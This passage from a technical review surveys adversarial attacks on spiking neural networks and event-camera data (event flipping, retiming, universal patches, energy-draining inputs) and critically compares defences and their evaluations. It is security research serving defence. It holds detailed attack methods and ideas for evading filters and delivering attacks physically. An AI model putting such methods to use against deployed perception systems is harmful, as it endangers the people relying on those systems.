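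A solver then searches for a similar step that changes few cells. On a spiking network, the step becomes too small near the boundary to push any neuron across its threshold, so the output spikes stay the same and the attack stalls. SpikeFool therefore enforces a minimum step size, without which it succeeded on only 12.9% of 100 N-MNIST recordings. It also rounds to whole events at every iteration. Among inputs that the network had classified correctly, the full attack succeeded on 99.5% of N-MNIST recordings and all gestures.

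*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* presents the sparse dynamic attack (SDA), which checks its candidates more carefully. SDA takes the ten cells with the most promising gradients, and ten more at each further iteration. It runs the network once per candidate, with that cell flipped, and keeps the flips that reduce the correct class's lead. Once the network gives a wrong answer, the attack sorts the flips by their measured effect and uses a binary search to find how many of the weakest it can undo. This search is fast, but it may miss a smaller set of flips because a flip's effect can depend on the others.

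With no limit on flips, SDA succeeded on all 100 recordings it attacked from each dataset. It needed a median of 171 flips on N-MNIST, 303 on CIFAR10-DVS and about 770 on DVS-Gesture. SpikeFool needed 356, 491 and 1,908, and failed on 31% of the DVS-Gesture recordings. With fewer than 800 flips, SDA succeeded on 99% of recordings from N-MNIST, 82% from CIFAR10-DVS and 52% from DVS-Gesture.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos give every cell an adjustable flip probability and flip those above one half, instead of choosing cells one by one. The network always receives a valid binary recording, while the backward pass ignores the rounding and adjusts the probabilities. The loss favours few changes, fewer output spikes for the original class and a clear lead for the new one. The attack succeeded on every correctly classified recording they tried, including 9,921 from the Spiking Heidelberg Digits (SHD),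 a dataset of spoken digits converted to spikes by a model of the inner ear. However, many of the recordings came from the training data. The attack covered 1,304 gestures, for example, but the test set contained only 261.

Papers often report the size of an attack's change as a percentage of all cells, which makes attacks hard to compare when their grids differ in size. Raptis and Stratigopoulos report changing 0.0305% of cells on N-MNIST against SpikeFool's 0.1845%, and 0.0018% against 0.0065% on gestures. But their grids have five times as many cells on N-MNIST and ten times as many on gestures. They therefore flipped about 212 cells against SpikeFool's 256 on N-MNIST, but about 855 against 309 on gestures. These counts are still not directly comparable, because the networks differed and Büchel and colleagues used 200-millisecond slices of gestures instead of 1.45 seconds.

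Measuring an attack by the percentage of cells it changes can also make it look less noticeable than it is, because many cells are empty. In Yu and colleagues' version of N-MNIST, 400 events make up 14.2% of a recording's events but would fill only 1.7% of its cells.

### One pattern for every recording

All of these attacks compute a new change for each recording, which is too slow for live use. Raptis and Stratigopoulos's attack took an average of 2.5 seconds for a gesture lasting 1.45 seconds, and almost ten seconds for a spoken digit lasting about one second. An attacker can avoid this delay by preparing a universal pattern in advance.

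Raptis and Stratigopoulos build a single attack pattern for many recordings by running the dataset through the network once and adding up the gradients. Cells that matter for many recordings accumulate large values, and these cells form the pattern. The attack caused errors on 87.7% of gestures and 78.4% of spoken digits. However, the gesture pattern occupies about 37,500 cells, roughly 44 times as many as their attack on a single recording uses.

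Büchel and colleagues instead concentrate the events in a patch placed in the area where the hand moves. They optimise the patch with PGD over many training recordings, at random positions, until the network outputs a chosen gesture. The average success rate was 77%. Raptis and Stratigopoulos count any wrong answer as a success, which makes a high rate easier to reach than when the network has to output one particular gesture. They nevertheless conclude from their higher rate that their pattern is better. Büchel and colleagues also tested random patches of the same size. This is a useful control because a large burst of events may confuse a network however the events are arranged. Raptis and Stratigopoulos report no such control.

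### Moving events in time

An attacker can also leave every event in place on the sensor and change only when it occurs. Take a neuron that receives events $s_t$ and has the potential

$$V_t = 0.5\,V_{t-1} + 0.7\,s_t$$

with a threshold of 1. Events at steps 1 and 2 bring the potential to 0.7 and then to $0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05$, so the neuron fires. If the second event arrives at step 3 instead, the potential decays to 0.35 and then 0.175 before the event raises it to 0.875. The neuron stays silent, although it has received the same number of events from the same pixels. A monitor that counts events per pixel would notice nothing. Without the leak, the potential would reach 1.4 in both cases and the attack would only delay the spike.

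*Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-based Data* (Lee and Myung, 2022) is an early study of attacks on event data, using ordinary, non-spiking networks. These networks use each event's timestamp as a number, so PGD can shift it gradually. With ten time bins, shifting alone succeeded on 95.5% of recordings of everyday objects, whereas adding events alone succeeded on 14.7%. In another test, success fell from 95.1% to 90.7% when shifts could be five times as large. Lee and Myung explain that a large shift can move an event into another bin that contains similar information. But a larger budget still permits all the smaller shifts, so their three-step search must have missed better attacks.

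#### Yu and colleagues' rules and budgets

Yu and colleagues adapted retiming to spiking networks and binned events. They treat each pair of pixel and polarity as a separate line of time bins. For an event in bin $s$ on line $j$, the attacker chooses a whole number $\delta_{s,j}$ and moves the event to bin $s + \delta_{s,j}$. The event must stay within the recording and on its own line. Under a capacity rule, no two events on a line can end up in the same bin, because a binary cell would merge them, deleting one. On integer grids, the attack moves a cell's entire count together.

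They limit the attacker in three ways:

$$\max_{s,j} |\delta_{s,j}| \le \varepsilon_\infty, \qquad \sum_{s,j} |\delta_{s,j}| \le \varepsilon_1, \qquad \#\{(s,j) : \delta_{s,j} \ne 0\} \le \varepsilon_0$$

These budgets cap the shift of any single event, the total of all shifts, and the number of events moved. Moving one event by three bins and another by one gives a largest shift of 3, a total of 4 and a count of 2. The budget on single shifts lets the attacker move every event in the recording, so an attack that succeeds under it may have needed many changes.

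#### Projection inside the search

The search keeps a score for every event and every possible shift, and turns the scores into probabilities $\pi$. It then works with two versions of the attacked recording. In the soft version, each event is spread over the bins in proportion to its probabilities:

$$\tilde{x}_{t,j} = \sum_s \pi_{s,j}(t - s)\, x_{s,j}$$

An event with a 60% chance of staying in its time bin and a 40% chance of moving one bin later contributes 0.6 to its original cell and 0.4 to the next. This fractional version has useful gradients, but no camera could produce it.

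The strict version contains only whole events. The algorithm sorts all possible moves by probability and goes down the list once. It accepts a move if the event has not already moved, the target cell is free and the move fits within the budget. A cell that still holds its original event does not count as free, so two events can't waste the budget by swapping places.

At each iteration, the network receives the strict version, and the gradient flows back through the soft one. The attack then updates the scores to increase the loss minus two penalties, one for crowding several events into one cell and one for exceeding the budget. Yu and colleagues call this projection in the loop. On binary gestures with a total shift of 8,000 bins, the full attack succeeded 98.5% of the time. The rate fell to 84.3% when the network received the soft version during the search, and to 76.6% without the budget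 penalty.

#### Results on binary and integer grids

Yu and colleagues attacked only recordings that the networks had classified correctly: all such gestures in the test set, 1,000 digits from N-MNIST, and 100 recordings from CIFAR10-DVS. They divided each recording into ten time bins. The table shows success rates for one design, a convolutional spiking network called VGGSNN.

| Dataset | Attacker's budget | Binary grid | Integer grid |
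|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | Each event by up to 1 bin | 98.9% | 46.3% |
| N-MNIST | Total shift of 1,000 bins | 94.7% | 39.9% |
| N-MNIST | 300 moves | 81.8% | 11.2% |
| DVS-Gesture | Each event by up to 1 bin | 96.4% | 65.9% |
| DVS-Gesture | Total shift of 8,000 bins | 98.5% | 55.0% |
| DVS-Gesture | 4,000 moves | 98.9% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Each event by up to 1 bin | 100% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Total shift of 8,000 bins | 98.0% | 67.0% |

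On binary gestures, moving 4,000 events in time (2.45% of the total) succeeded in at least 98.5% of cases for all three network designs. Moving the same number on binary CIFAR10-DVS succeeded in 73% to 100% of cases. Many of the moved gesture events were in the background, not on the moving arm, so the networks evidently rely on timing that has little to do with the gesture.

Integer grids were more robust than binary grids, with almost the same clean accuracy. Yu and colleagues argue that event counts vary more smoothly than binary values, and that the network's normalisation then shrinks the effect of a given change. Their derivation only partly supports this, because it gives upper bounds for changes of equal size, and moving a packet of several events is a larger change than moving one. The advantage also shrinks as the attack is allowed more moves. With 8,000 moves, it succeeded on 95.9%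 of gestures represented as integer grids.

Some comparisons give retiming a larger effective budget than attacks that add and delete events. Moving an event changes two cells but counts as one change, while SDA and SpikeFool count each cell separately. With a budget of 4,000 on binary gestures, retiming fooled VGGSNN 98.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% for SDA and 25.5% for SpikeFool. With 2,000 moves, which also change up to 4,000 cells, retiming succeeded 87.2% of the time. An attacker who can add and delete events could copy any of these 2,000-move retimings by deleting each event and adding it elsewhere, so SpikeFool's low rate reflects a poor search, and even SDA missed some successful attacks within its budget.

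Retiming can also work for an attacker who doesn't have the model's weights. Binary gesture recordings attacked on VGGSNN with 4,000 moves fooled a different convolutional spiking network 81.0% of the time and a spiking transformer 55.4% of the time. Forcing the network to output a specific wrong class is much harder. On integer gestures, 12,000 moves produced a randomly chosen target class only 30.8% of the time, about the same as SDA.

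Yu and colleagues consider retiming realistic because event cameras have timing noise. This is doubtful with ten bins. Dividing a 300-millisecond N-MNIST recording into ten equal bins makes each one 30 milliseconds long, whereas an event camera's timing is accurate to around a microsecond. Sensor noise can move an event into the next bin only if it was already very close to the edge, and the attack's budgets don't limit moves to such events. The number of bins also affects the results. With 40 bins instead of ten, the success rate for 4,000 moves on binary gestures fell from 98.9% to 13.3%. Finer bins create more occupied cells, so the same number of moves affects a smaller share of the recording.

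All these rates come from a search that can miss harmful retimings, unlike the exhaustive counts that researchers have made for speech.

### Adversarial training against retiming

Yu and colleagues also trained VGGSNN on retimed gestures. The table compares its robust accuracy with that of a normally trained network, both under the type of attack used in training. The normal network's robust accuracy follows from its clean accuracy and the attack's success rate.

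| Grid | Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, normal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Each event by up to 1 bin | 22.9% | 9.7% | 3.4% |
| Binary | Total shift of 8,000 bins | 48.3% | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| Binary | 4,000 moves | 22.6% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Integer | Each event by up to 1 bin | 52.1% | 27.1% | 32.3% |
| Integer | Total shift of 8,000 bins | 68.8% | 54.5% | 42.7% |
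| Integer | 4,000 moves | 72.2% | 51.4% | 30.9% |

The defence failed on binary grids, where clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to between 22.6% and 48.3%, and robust accuracy stayed close to or below the 9% expected from random guessing among 11 gestures. On integer grids, training against a limited total shift or a limited number of moves improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy by more than 20 points. Training against one-bin shifts of every event made the network less accurate, even under that attack.

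The training attack may be part of the problem. To save time, Yu and colleagues optimised it on the soft version and projected only at the end, although they had found in their own tests that this made the attack weaker. They also tried TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy on clean inputs against consistency under attack. Its best setting on the binary grid kept 53.5% clean accuracy, but robust accuracy under one-bin shifts was only about 14%. Training against all three budgets together brought no clear benefit.

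Lee and Myung had more success with non-spiking networks. Adversarial training raised accuracy under retiming from 3.0% to 52.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 80.7%. They started from a trained network and mixed clean recordings with attacked ones, which may have protected the clean accuracy. However, the attack in this test was probably weak, so the network may be less robust than it looks. When the attacker could also add events, accuracy was 22.9%.

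Simple filters did little better against Yu and colleagues' attack. Averaging neighbouring pixels in every recording cut the attack's success rate for 4,000 moves from 98.5% to 3.0%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 95.1% to 22.9%.

### Attacks on energy use

In July 2026, Raptis and Stratigopoulos turned the flip-probability method against energy use. The attacker's aim is to increase the number of synaptic operations while the network still predicts the same class. For a recording of $T$ steps, the main part of the loss is

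$$\sum_n \max\left(0,\; T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} S_n[t]\right)$$

where $S_n[t]$ is the output of neuron $n$ at step $t$. This is zero only if every neuron fires at every step. A second term keeps the output neuron of the original class active, and a third discourages unnecessary flips.

They also built a universal pattern for each dataset from only ten training recordings per class. The pattern flips each cell it covers, adding an event if the cell is empty or deleting the event if there is one.

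| Dataset | Attack | Synaptic operations | Class kept | Cells flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | One per recording | 1.50 times | 99.5% | 5,494 |
| SHD | One per recording | 1.61 times | 99.9% | 2,167 |
| DVS-Gesture | One per recording | 2.60 times | 98.5% | 54,569 |
| N-MNIST | Fixed pattern | 1.19 times | 91% | 2,936 |
| SHD | Fixed pattern | 1.24 times | 73% | 304 |
| DVS-Gesture | Fixed pattern | 1.09 times | 89% | 30,465 |

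The attacks on individual recordings are hard to notice from the output, but they are slow. Finding the best one for a single gesture took an average of four minutes on a data-centre graphics card. The fixed patterns need almost no computation once generated, but they are easier to notice than an energy attack should be. They changed the predicted class in 9% to 27% of recordings and reduced accuracy by 5.6 to 10.4 percentage points. On N-MNIST, the fixed pattern also delayed the network's decision by about 42 of 300 time steps.

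Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimated the energy figures from the published Loihi figure mentioned earlier rather than measuring a chip. They estimate that the attack on individual recordings raises the energy per gesture from 8.98 to 22.22 millijoules, and that the fixed pattern adds 0.81 millijoules. The method leaves out the energy for updating membrane potentials and the chip's idle power. If an attack leaves those unchanged, the chip's total consumption rises by a smaller factor than the table suggests.

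The added energy is also small in absolute terms. At one gesture per second, the fixed pattern would use an extra 7 watt-hours a year, less than a typical phone battery holds. That could still matter for a tiny sensor that runs for years on one battery, but it would hardly matter for a drone, whose motors use far more.

### Tests on chips and sensors

Almost all the results above, including every retiming and energy result, come from simulation. The main exception is from Büchel and colleagues, who ran adversarially modified recordings on Speck2b, a prototype chip with up to 327,000 spiking neurons. They describe this as the first demonstration of adversarial examples on neuromorphic hardware (chips built for spiking networks).

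The attacks might not have worked on the chip, because the simulation works in time bins, whereas the chip has no common clock and updates each neuron when an event arrives. Events that arrive close together may change order or wait in a buffer, and the chip stores each weight with only eight bits. Büchel and colleagues therefore computed the attacks in simulation, using finer bins of two milliseconds for gestures. They then identified the new events and inserted them into the original list with timestamps. For simplicity, they ignored deletions, which were rare (one for every 28 additions on N-MNIST).

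They report that the attacks also worked on the chip, so the differences between simulation and hardware do not automatically protect a network. However, a separate circuit fed the chip events from stored recordings instead of using Speck2b's built-in event camera. The test therefore covers an attacker with access to the data link, but does not show that anyone could cause the same events by changing the scene. Raptis and Stratigopoulos also cite their own September 2026 demonstration on Loihi.

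Most methods of delivering these attacks physically have been proposed but not tested. Raptis and Stratigopoulos suggest that a fixed light source or stuck pixels could produce their energy pattern, and that an attacker could play their pattern for spoken digits as sound. They tested neither idea. A steady light would not work on a camera at rest, and an attacker could not freely choose the events that a flickering light produces. With a contrast threshold of 0.2, a light that triples a pixel's brightness causes five positive events as it comes on and five negative ones as it goes off. The universal patterns are not constrained to pair events in this way. They also specify the time of each event from the start of the recording, so the attacker would have to synchronise the light with the network's input window. Retiming events exactly would be harder still, because the attacker would have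 to control how the brightness of each affected pixel changes.

Printed and worn patterns are similarly difficult to use, since the events they cause depend on how they move in front of the camera. None of these studies put a printed, worn or flickering pattern in front of a real event camera. A related attack did use event cameras in a real environment, according to the title of *Flashy Backdoor* by Riaño and colleagues (2025), which Raptis and Stratigopoulos cite. This attack is a backdoor, so its success would not show that a cleanly trained network is vulnerable to the same pattern.

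## Experiments that compare defences

Without a defence, a spiking network keeps almost no accuracy under an iterative attack. *SNN-RAT* (Ding, Bu and colleagues, 2022) tested a 16-layer network that classified 94.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced the network's accuracy to 0.00% when the attack computed gradients through a surrogate, but only to 59.1% when it computed them on a non-spiking copy of the network, as Sharmin and colleagues had done. Testing with only the second attack would have made almost any defence look successful.

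Most of the defences below have been tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the same budget of 8/255, but the attacks differed greatly in strength. Only four have been tested against the adaptive surrogate attack described earlier.

### Training on attacked inputs

The budget used in adversarial training varies between papers and has a large effect on clean accuracy. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients* (Liu, Bu and colleagues, 2024) reports a 16-layer network trained at 2/255, a quarter of the budget used in testing. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.9% to 91.0%. Wang and colleagues trained a different network at the full 8/255, and its clean accuracy was 78.7%. Adversarial training is also slow. For an 11-layer network, Liu and colleagues measured 65 seconds per pass through the data without attacks and 459 seconds with five-step PGD.

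TRADES splits the aim in two. One term rewards correct answers on clean inputs, and the other penalises any difference between the network's answers to the clean input $x$ and the attacked input $x'$:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_w(x), y\big) + c\,\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(f_w(x)\,\|\,f_w(x')\big)\Big]$$

The weight $c$ sets how much clean accuracy the engineer will give up for consistency.

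Regularised adversarial training (RAT), the method in *SNN-RAT*, also limits how much each layer can amplify a disturbance. Let $D_l$ be the number of spikes in layer $l$ that an attack adds or removes over the whole run. Ding and colleagues prove that

$$D_l \le \frac{\Lambda_l^2}{\theta^2}\,D_{l-1} + \Gamma_l, \qquad \Lambda_l = \max_{s \in \{-1,0,1\}^n,\; s \ne 0} \frac{\|W_l\, s\|_2}{\|s\|_2}$$

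where $\theta$ is the threshold and $W_l$ holds the layer's weights. Two sets of binary spikes can differ only by −1, 0 or 1 in each place, so $\Lambda_l$ can't exceed the largest stretching factor of $W_l$ for arbitrary inputs. Ding and colleagues offer this as a reason why spiking networks might be more robust than ordinary ones. During training they penalise the weights to keep $\Lambda_l$ small, and they use a mixture of single-step attacks, which takes 134 seconds per pass by Liu and colleagues' measurement.

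The constant $\Gamma_l$ makes the bound useless as a guarantee. For $N$ neurons without a leak that run for $T$ steps,

$$\Gamma_l = N\,T\,(T+1)\left[\frac{\gamma}{\theta} + \Big(\frac{\gamma}{\theta}\Big)^2\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is twice the largest input that any neuron in the layer can receive in one step. A neuron can fire within $T$ steps only if that largest input is at least $\theta/T$, so $\gamma$ is at least $2\theta/T$ and $\Gamma_l$ is more than $2NT$. But the layer has only $NT$ spikes that an attack could change. Ding and colleagues concede that their estimate of $\Gamma_l$ is very loose. The theorem gives a motive for the penalty, and the case for RAT has to rest on experiments.

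Those experiments disagree about RAT. In *Accuracy-Robustness Trade Off via Spiking Neural Network Gradient Sparsity Trail*, Luu (2025) quotes figures for RAT of 92.7% clean accuracy and 22.7% under seven-step PGD for the 16-layer network. In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that RAT did slightly better than plain adversarial training under 40 PGD steps (14.2% against 12.9%). Liu and colleagues found that it did much worse under 50 steps (4.3% against 14.6%). They tried several gradients on each image and counted the network as fooled if any of them worked, which may explain part of the difference.

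### Penalising the input gradient

Liu and colleagues started from the observation that spiking networks tolerate random noise far better than adversarial changes of the same size. Let $g$ be the gradient of the correct class's probability with respect to the image. For small $\varepsilon$, noise spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ changes that probability by a mean square of $\varepsilon^2\|g\|_2^2/3$, while the worst change has a square of $\varepsilon^2\|g\|_1^2$. The ratio is

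$$3 \;\le\; 3\,\frac{\|g\|_1^2}{\|g\|_2^2} \;\le\; 3\,\|g\|_0$$

where $\|g\|_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. If all 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image are equally large, the ratio is 9,216, so the worst change has 96 times the effect of typical noise. If only one entry is not zero, the ratio is 3. Liu and colleagues concluded that training should make the gradient sparse.

A network can have a low ratio and still do badly under both noise and attack, because the ratio stays the same if every entry of $g$ doubles. The proof also assumes that the network is smooth, but the gradient here is a surrogate gradient.

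The penalty they actually use is different from a count of non-zero entries, which is too hard to minimise. They replace it with the sum of the entries' sizes and estimate that sum with one extra run of the network:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\,\left|\frac{p_y(x + h\,d) - p_y(x)}{h}\right|, \qquad d = \text{sign}(g)$$

Here $p_y$ is the correct class's probability computed over only that class and its strongest rival, $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight, and $h$ is 0.01. Halving every entry halves the penalty without making anything sparser. But the extra run uses real spikes, so the training acts on the network's actual response near the image. That seems to me the best reason to expect real robustness from this method, and it does not depend on the theorem.

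The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for the 16-layer network on CIFAR-10. Their attack combined three surrogate shapes with the rate-based gradient of Bu and colleagues.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 50-step PGD | 10-step APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 91.0% | 14.6% | 9.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 86.6% | 11.7% | 8.3% |
| Both | 85.6% | 36.7% | 29.0% |

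The combination does much better than either part alone. On CIFAR10-DVS, its accuracy under 50-step PGD was 61.2%, compared with 51.6% for adversarial training and 4.4% for ordinary training. The attack added small fractional changes to binned events, which no event camera could produce, so the result is little evidence of how well the combination resists added, deleted or retimed events.

### Keeping potentials away from the threshold

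A neuron whose potential lies close to its threshold needs only a small push to change its output. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, therefore penalise the share of potentials that fall within the surrogate's width $\gamma$ of the threshold. If the distances from the threshold follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, that share is

$$\Omega = \Phi\Big(\frac{\gamma - \mu}{\sigma}\Big) - \Phi\Big(\frac{-\gamma - \mu}{\sigma}\Big)$$

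where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The training loss adds the average of $\Omega$ over layers, channels and time steps. With $\gamma = 1$, moving from $\mu = -1$ and $\sigma = 1$ to $\mu = -2$ and $\sigma = 1.5$ cuts the share from 48% to 23%. Jiang and colleagues observed this kind of shift during training, towards a lower mean and a wider spread.

But $\gamma$ belongs to the surrogate, which an attacker can replace. With $\gamma = 2$, the share in the second case returns to 50%.

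A network can also lower $\Omega$ without becoming more robust. For example, a neuron in a single time step with a threshold of 1, a weight of 0.5 and an input of 1 has a potential of 0.5, and it fires only if the input exceeds 2. Doubling the weight and subtracting 1 from the potential lowers the potential to 0, twice as far from the threshold, but the neuron still fires only if the input exceeds 2. A triangular surrogate of width 1 gives a gradient of 0.5 in the first case and zero in the second, so the attacker loses the gradient even though the neuron's behaviour is unchanged.

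Threshold guarding optimisation (TGO), the method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, uses a similar penalty,

$$C = \frac{1}{TN}\sum \max\big(0,\; m - |V - \theta|\big)$$

which charges for every potential $V$ closer to the threshold than a margin $m$. The weight on this penalty rises during training, because a large weight at the start prevented the network from learning. Some neurons stay near the threshold anyway, so TGO adds random noise of spread $\sigma$ to each potential. A neuron then fires with probability $\Phi((V-\theta)/\sigma)$. With a spread of 0.2, pushing a potential up by 0.05 from the threshold raises the probability of a spike by only about 10 percentage points, whereas a neuron without noise can flip completely.

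The number of attack steps affects TGO's results more than those of most defences. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 42.5% under seven steps of PGD and 20.1% under 40. Without adversarial training, the figures were 11.7% and 0.5%. On CIFAR-100, Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared TGO with sparse gradients under APGD, again with adversarial training for both. TGO's accuracy was 18.9% after seven steps, against 14.5% for sparse gradients, but after 40 steps the figures were 7.5% and 7.2%. In that test they averaged each gradient over only three runs to deal with the noise.

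They also tested the two parts of TGO separately, on an 11-layer network trained with RAT on CIFAR-100:

| Added to RAT | Clean accuracy | FGSM | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | 20.9% | 6.9% |
| Threshold penalty | 61.4% | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| Noisy firing | 68.1% | 25.2% | 9.1% |
| Both | 63.3% | 33.8% | 9.3% |

The threshold penalty helped against one-step attacks but slightly hurt against 40-step attacks, as one would expect if it mostly made the gradient harder to follow. Noisy firing helped against 40-step attacks, but it also makes each gradient noisier, so the gain may shrink if the attacker averages gradients over many more runs.

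### Other neurons and architectures

The leak seems to give little protection, since networks with and without one differed by only about two points under Wang and colleagues' stronger attack. FEEL, a 2024 method, lets the leak vary and suppresses different image frequencies at different time steps.

DLIF, also from 2024 and by the lead author of *SNN-RAT*, treats the disturbance in the membrane potential as a dynamical system of its own and trains the network to keep it small. By itself it does very little. In Jiang and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, a DLIF network without adversarial training kept 0.08% under seven-step PGD. Combined with adversarial training, it holds up unusually well as the attack gets longer. On CIFAR-100, Wang, Zhang and colleagues list 15.2% after seven steps and 13.3% after 40, while TGO fell from 27.8% to 12.9% and sparse gradients from 21.9% to 9.8%. The ranking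 after 40 steps is the reverse of what a seven-step test would suggest for DLIF. (Its figures may come from its own paper, in which case the training was not identical.)

HoSNN raises each neuron's threshold while the network runs if the membrane potential drifts above its usual course, and lowers it if the potential drifts below. A fair test has to include this adjustment in the backward pass, since an attacker who treats the threshold as fixed computes the wrong gradient.

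Engineers can also convert an adversarially trained ordinary network into a spiking one instead of training a robust spiking network from scratch. Özdenizci and Legenstein, whose combined attack Liu and colleagues adopted, take this approach. *SNN-RAT*'s experiments on copied networks suggest that an attack designed for the ordinary original may transfer badly to the converted network and make it look safer than it is. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) looks for robustness in networks with few connections. Few connections do not imply a sparse input gradient, since a single path from each pixel is enough to make every entry non-zero.

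Temporal self-ensembles, a 2026 approach, treat the network at each time step as a separate classifier and are designed to keep a single change to the input from fooling all of them. But the attacker sees the whole ensemble and can add up the gradients from every step.

### Published figures side by side

The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 for each defence combined with adversarial training at 2/255. Every network has 11 layers except TGO's, which has 16.

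| Defence | Tested by | PGD steps | Gradient used by the attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAT | Jiang and colleagues | 7 | Training surrogate | 91.4% | 23.0% |
| DLIF | Jiang and colleagues | 7 | Training surrogate | 88.9% | 27.2% |
| Random gating of spikes | Jiang and colleagues | 7 | Training surrogate | 90.1% | 27.7% |
| FEEL | Jiang and colleagues | 7 | Training surrogate | 89.0% | 29.5% |
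| Sparse gradients | Jiang and colleagues | 7 | Training surrogate | 88.3% | 28.6% |
| MPD-SGR | Jiang and colleagues | 7 | Training surrogate | 90.7% | 33.4% |
| Sparse gradients | Liu and colleagues | 50 | Three surrogates and firing rates | 85.9% | 27.7% |
| TGO | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 40 | Apparently the training surrogate | 88.2% | 20.1% |

MPD-SGR had the highest robust accuracy of the defences that Jiang and colleagues tested, but an attack of seven steps with one surrogate gradient is a weak test. TGO's robust accuracy halved when the attack went from seven steps to 40. Jiang and colleagues also attacked MPD-SGR with a rate-based gradient, which was less effective than the surrogate in this test (accuracy was 36.4%) but sometimes more effective in others. For example, on CIFAR-100, FGSM reduced the accuracy of an MPD-SGR network without adversarial training to 34.5% with the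 surrogate gradient and 21.3% with the rate-based gradient.

### Filtering the input

Event cameras produce stray events, which engineers already filter out. A common filter keeps an event only if a neighbouring pixel recorded another shortly before. R-SNN, a 2021 defence, applies such noise filters to attacked recordings. They should remove isolated false events, but an attacker who knows about the filter can place events next to real ones or next to each other, and the patches of Büchel and colleagues were already dense. Filters also cannot restore deleted events, and the smoothing filter that Yu and colleagues tried against retiming greatly reduced accuracy on clean data.

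Sequence squeezing is a comparable defence for recurrent networks, developed for malware detectors that read a program's calls to the operating system. It sorts calls with similar meanings into groups and replaces each call with one representative of its group. The detector $f$ then scores both the original sequence $x$ and the squeezed sequence $q(x)$, and raises an alarm if

$$|f(x) - f(q(x))| > \tau$$

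for some tolerance $\tau$. The idea is that an attacker's inserted calls depend on fine distinctions that squeezing removes. In 2019 its developers reported that the success of an attack fell from 99.9% to 15%.

That is a large drop, but the grouping is a fixed lookup table, and an attacker who has it can squeeze each candidate sequence before choosing the next call to insert. The attacker then has to find calls that make both scores look harmless, which is harder than fooling one score, but nothing in the method prevents it. I would not rely on the 15% without a test against such an attacker. Luu also points out that feature squeezing, a similar method for images, detects and discards suspicious inputs instead of classifying them correctly. That is enough for a malware scanner, which can block a suspicious program, but a tracker that discards its camera's readings loses sight of the object.

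Far fewer published studies compare defences for recurrent networks than for spiking ones, and recurrent networks have no shared benchmark like the CIFAR-10 one used for spiking networks. Adversarial training can be applied to recurrent networks without change, since it requires only gradients through time.

### Four defences under one strong attack

Wang and colleagues trained the same network with four defences, each using five-step PGD at 8/255, and attacked all four versions in the same way. The table compares the success rates of two attacks: APGD using the surrogate gradient used in training, and their stronger attack.

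| Dataset | Defence | Clean accuracy | Success, training surrogate | Success, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 78.7% | 75.4% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | RAT | 80.0% | 70.8% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 81.1% | 66.3% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training with sparse gradients | 77.9% | 60.8% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 51.9% | 88.2% | 93.2% |
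| CIFAR-100 | RAT | 55.4% | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 57.1% | 84.3% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training with sparse gradients | 52.1% | 82.8% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Adversarial training | 79.7% | 36.1% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | RAT | 82.5% | 35.2% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | TRADES | 76.6% | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Adversarial training with sparse gradients | 79.4% | 36.3% | 43.6% |

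Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranges from 11.6% for plain adversarial training to 23.0% with sparse gradients, if the attack success rate counts all misclassified test images, as it appears to. Every defence was at least 13 points less accurate than under the weaker attack. The defences ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10 under both attacks, and again when Wang and colleagues strengthened the attack further by making the surrogate flatter for neurons whose potentials vary widely.

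On event data, the weaker attack showed little difference between the defences, with success rates all within about two points. Under the stronger attack the rates spanned 12 points, and TRADES was the most robust. RAT and sparse gradients differed by only ten recordings out of what seem to be 1,000, too few to rank them. The event results are also limited in the same way as Liu and colleagues' test, because the attack changes binned values gradually instead of flipping or moving events.

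The ranking might change if each defence were carefully tuned. Wang and colleagues gave RAT and the sparse-gradient penalty the same weight, 0.004, although the two penalties measure different things, and Liu and colleagues had used 0.002 on CIFAR-10. The comparison also left out MPD-SGR, TGO, DLIF and HoSNN, so the published evidence that they outperform sparse gradients still comes from weaker attacks.

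All four defences were trained on attacks that used the training surrogate, which Wang and colleagues consider far from the worst case. By their figures, the adaptive surrogate takes about a third longer per step. The results suggest that training against it may be a better use of effort than adding another penalty, but the comparison did not test this.

### Whether sparse gradients protect or mask

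A sparse gradient may mean that few pixels affect the output, or that the surrogate gradient picks up only a few of the pixels that do. Liu and colleagues' explanation of their method is consistent with both. They describe an ideal case in which each image sits at a local minimum, so that attackers are "unable to generate adversarial examples through gradient-based methods". That would be gradient masking if an adversarial example still existed slightly further from the image.

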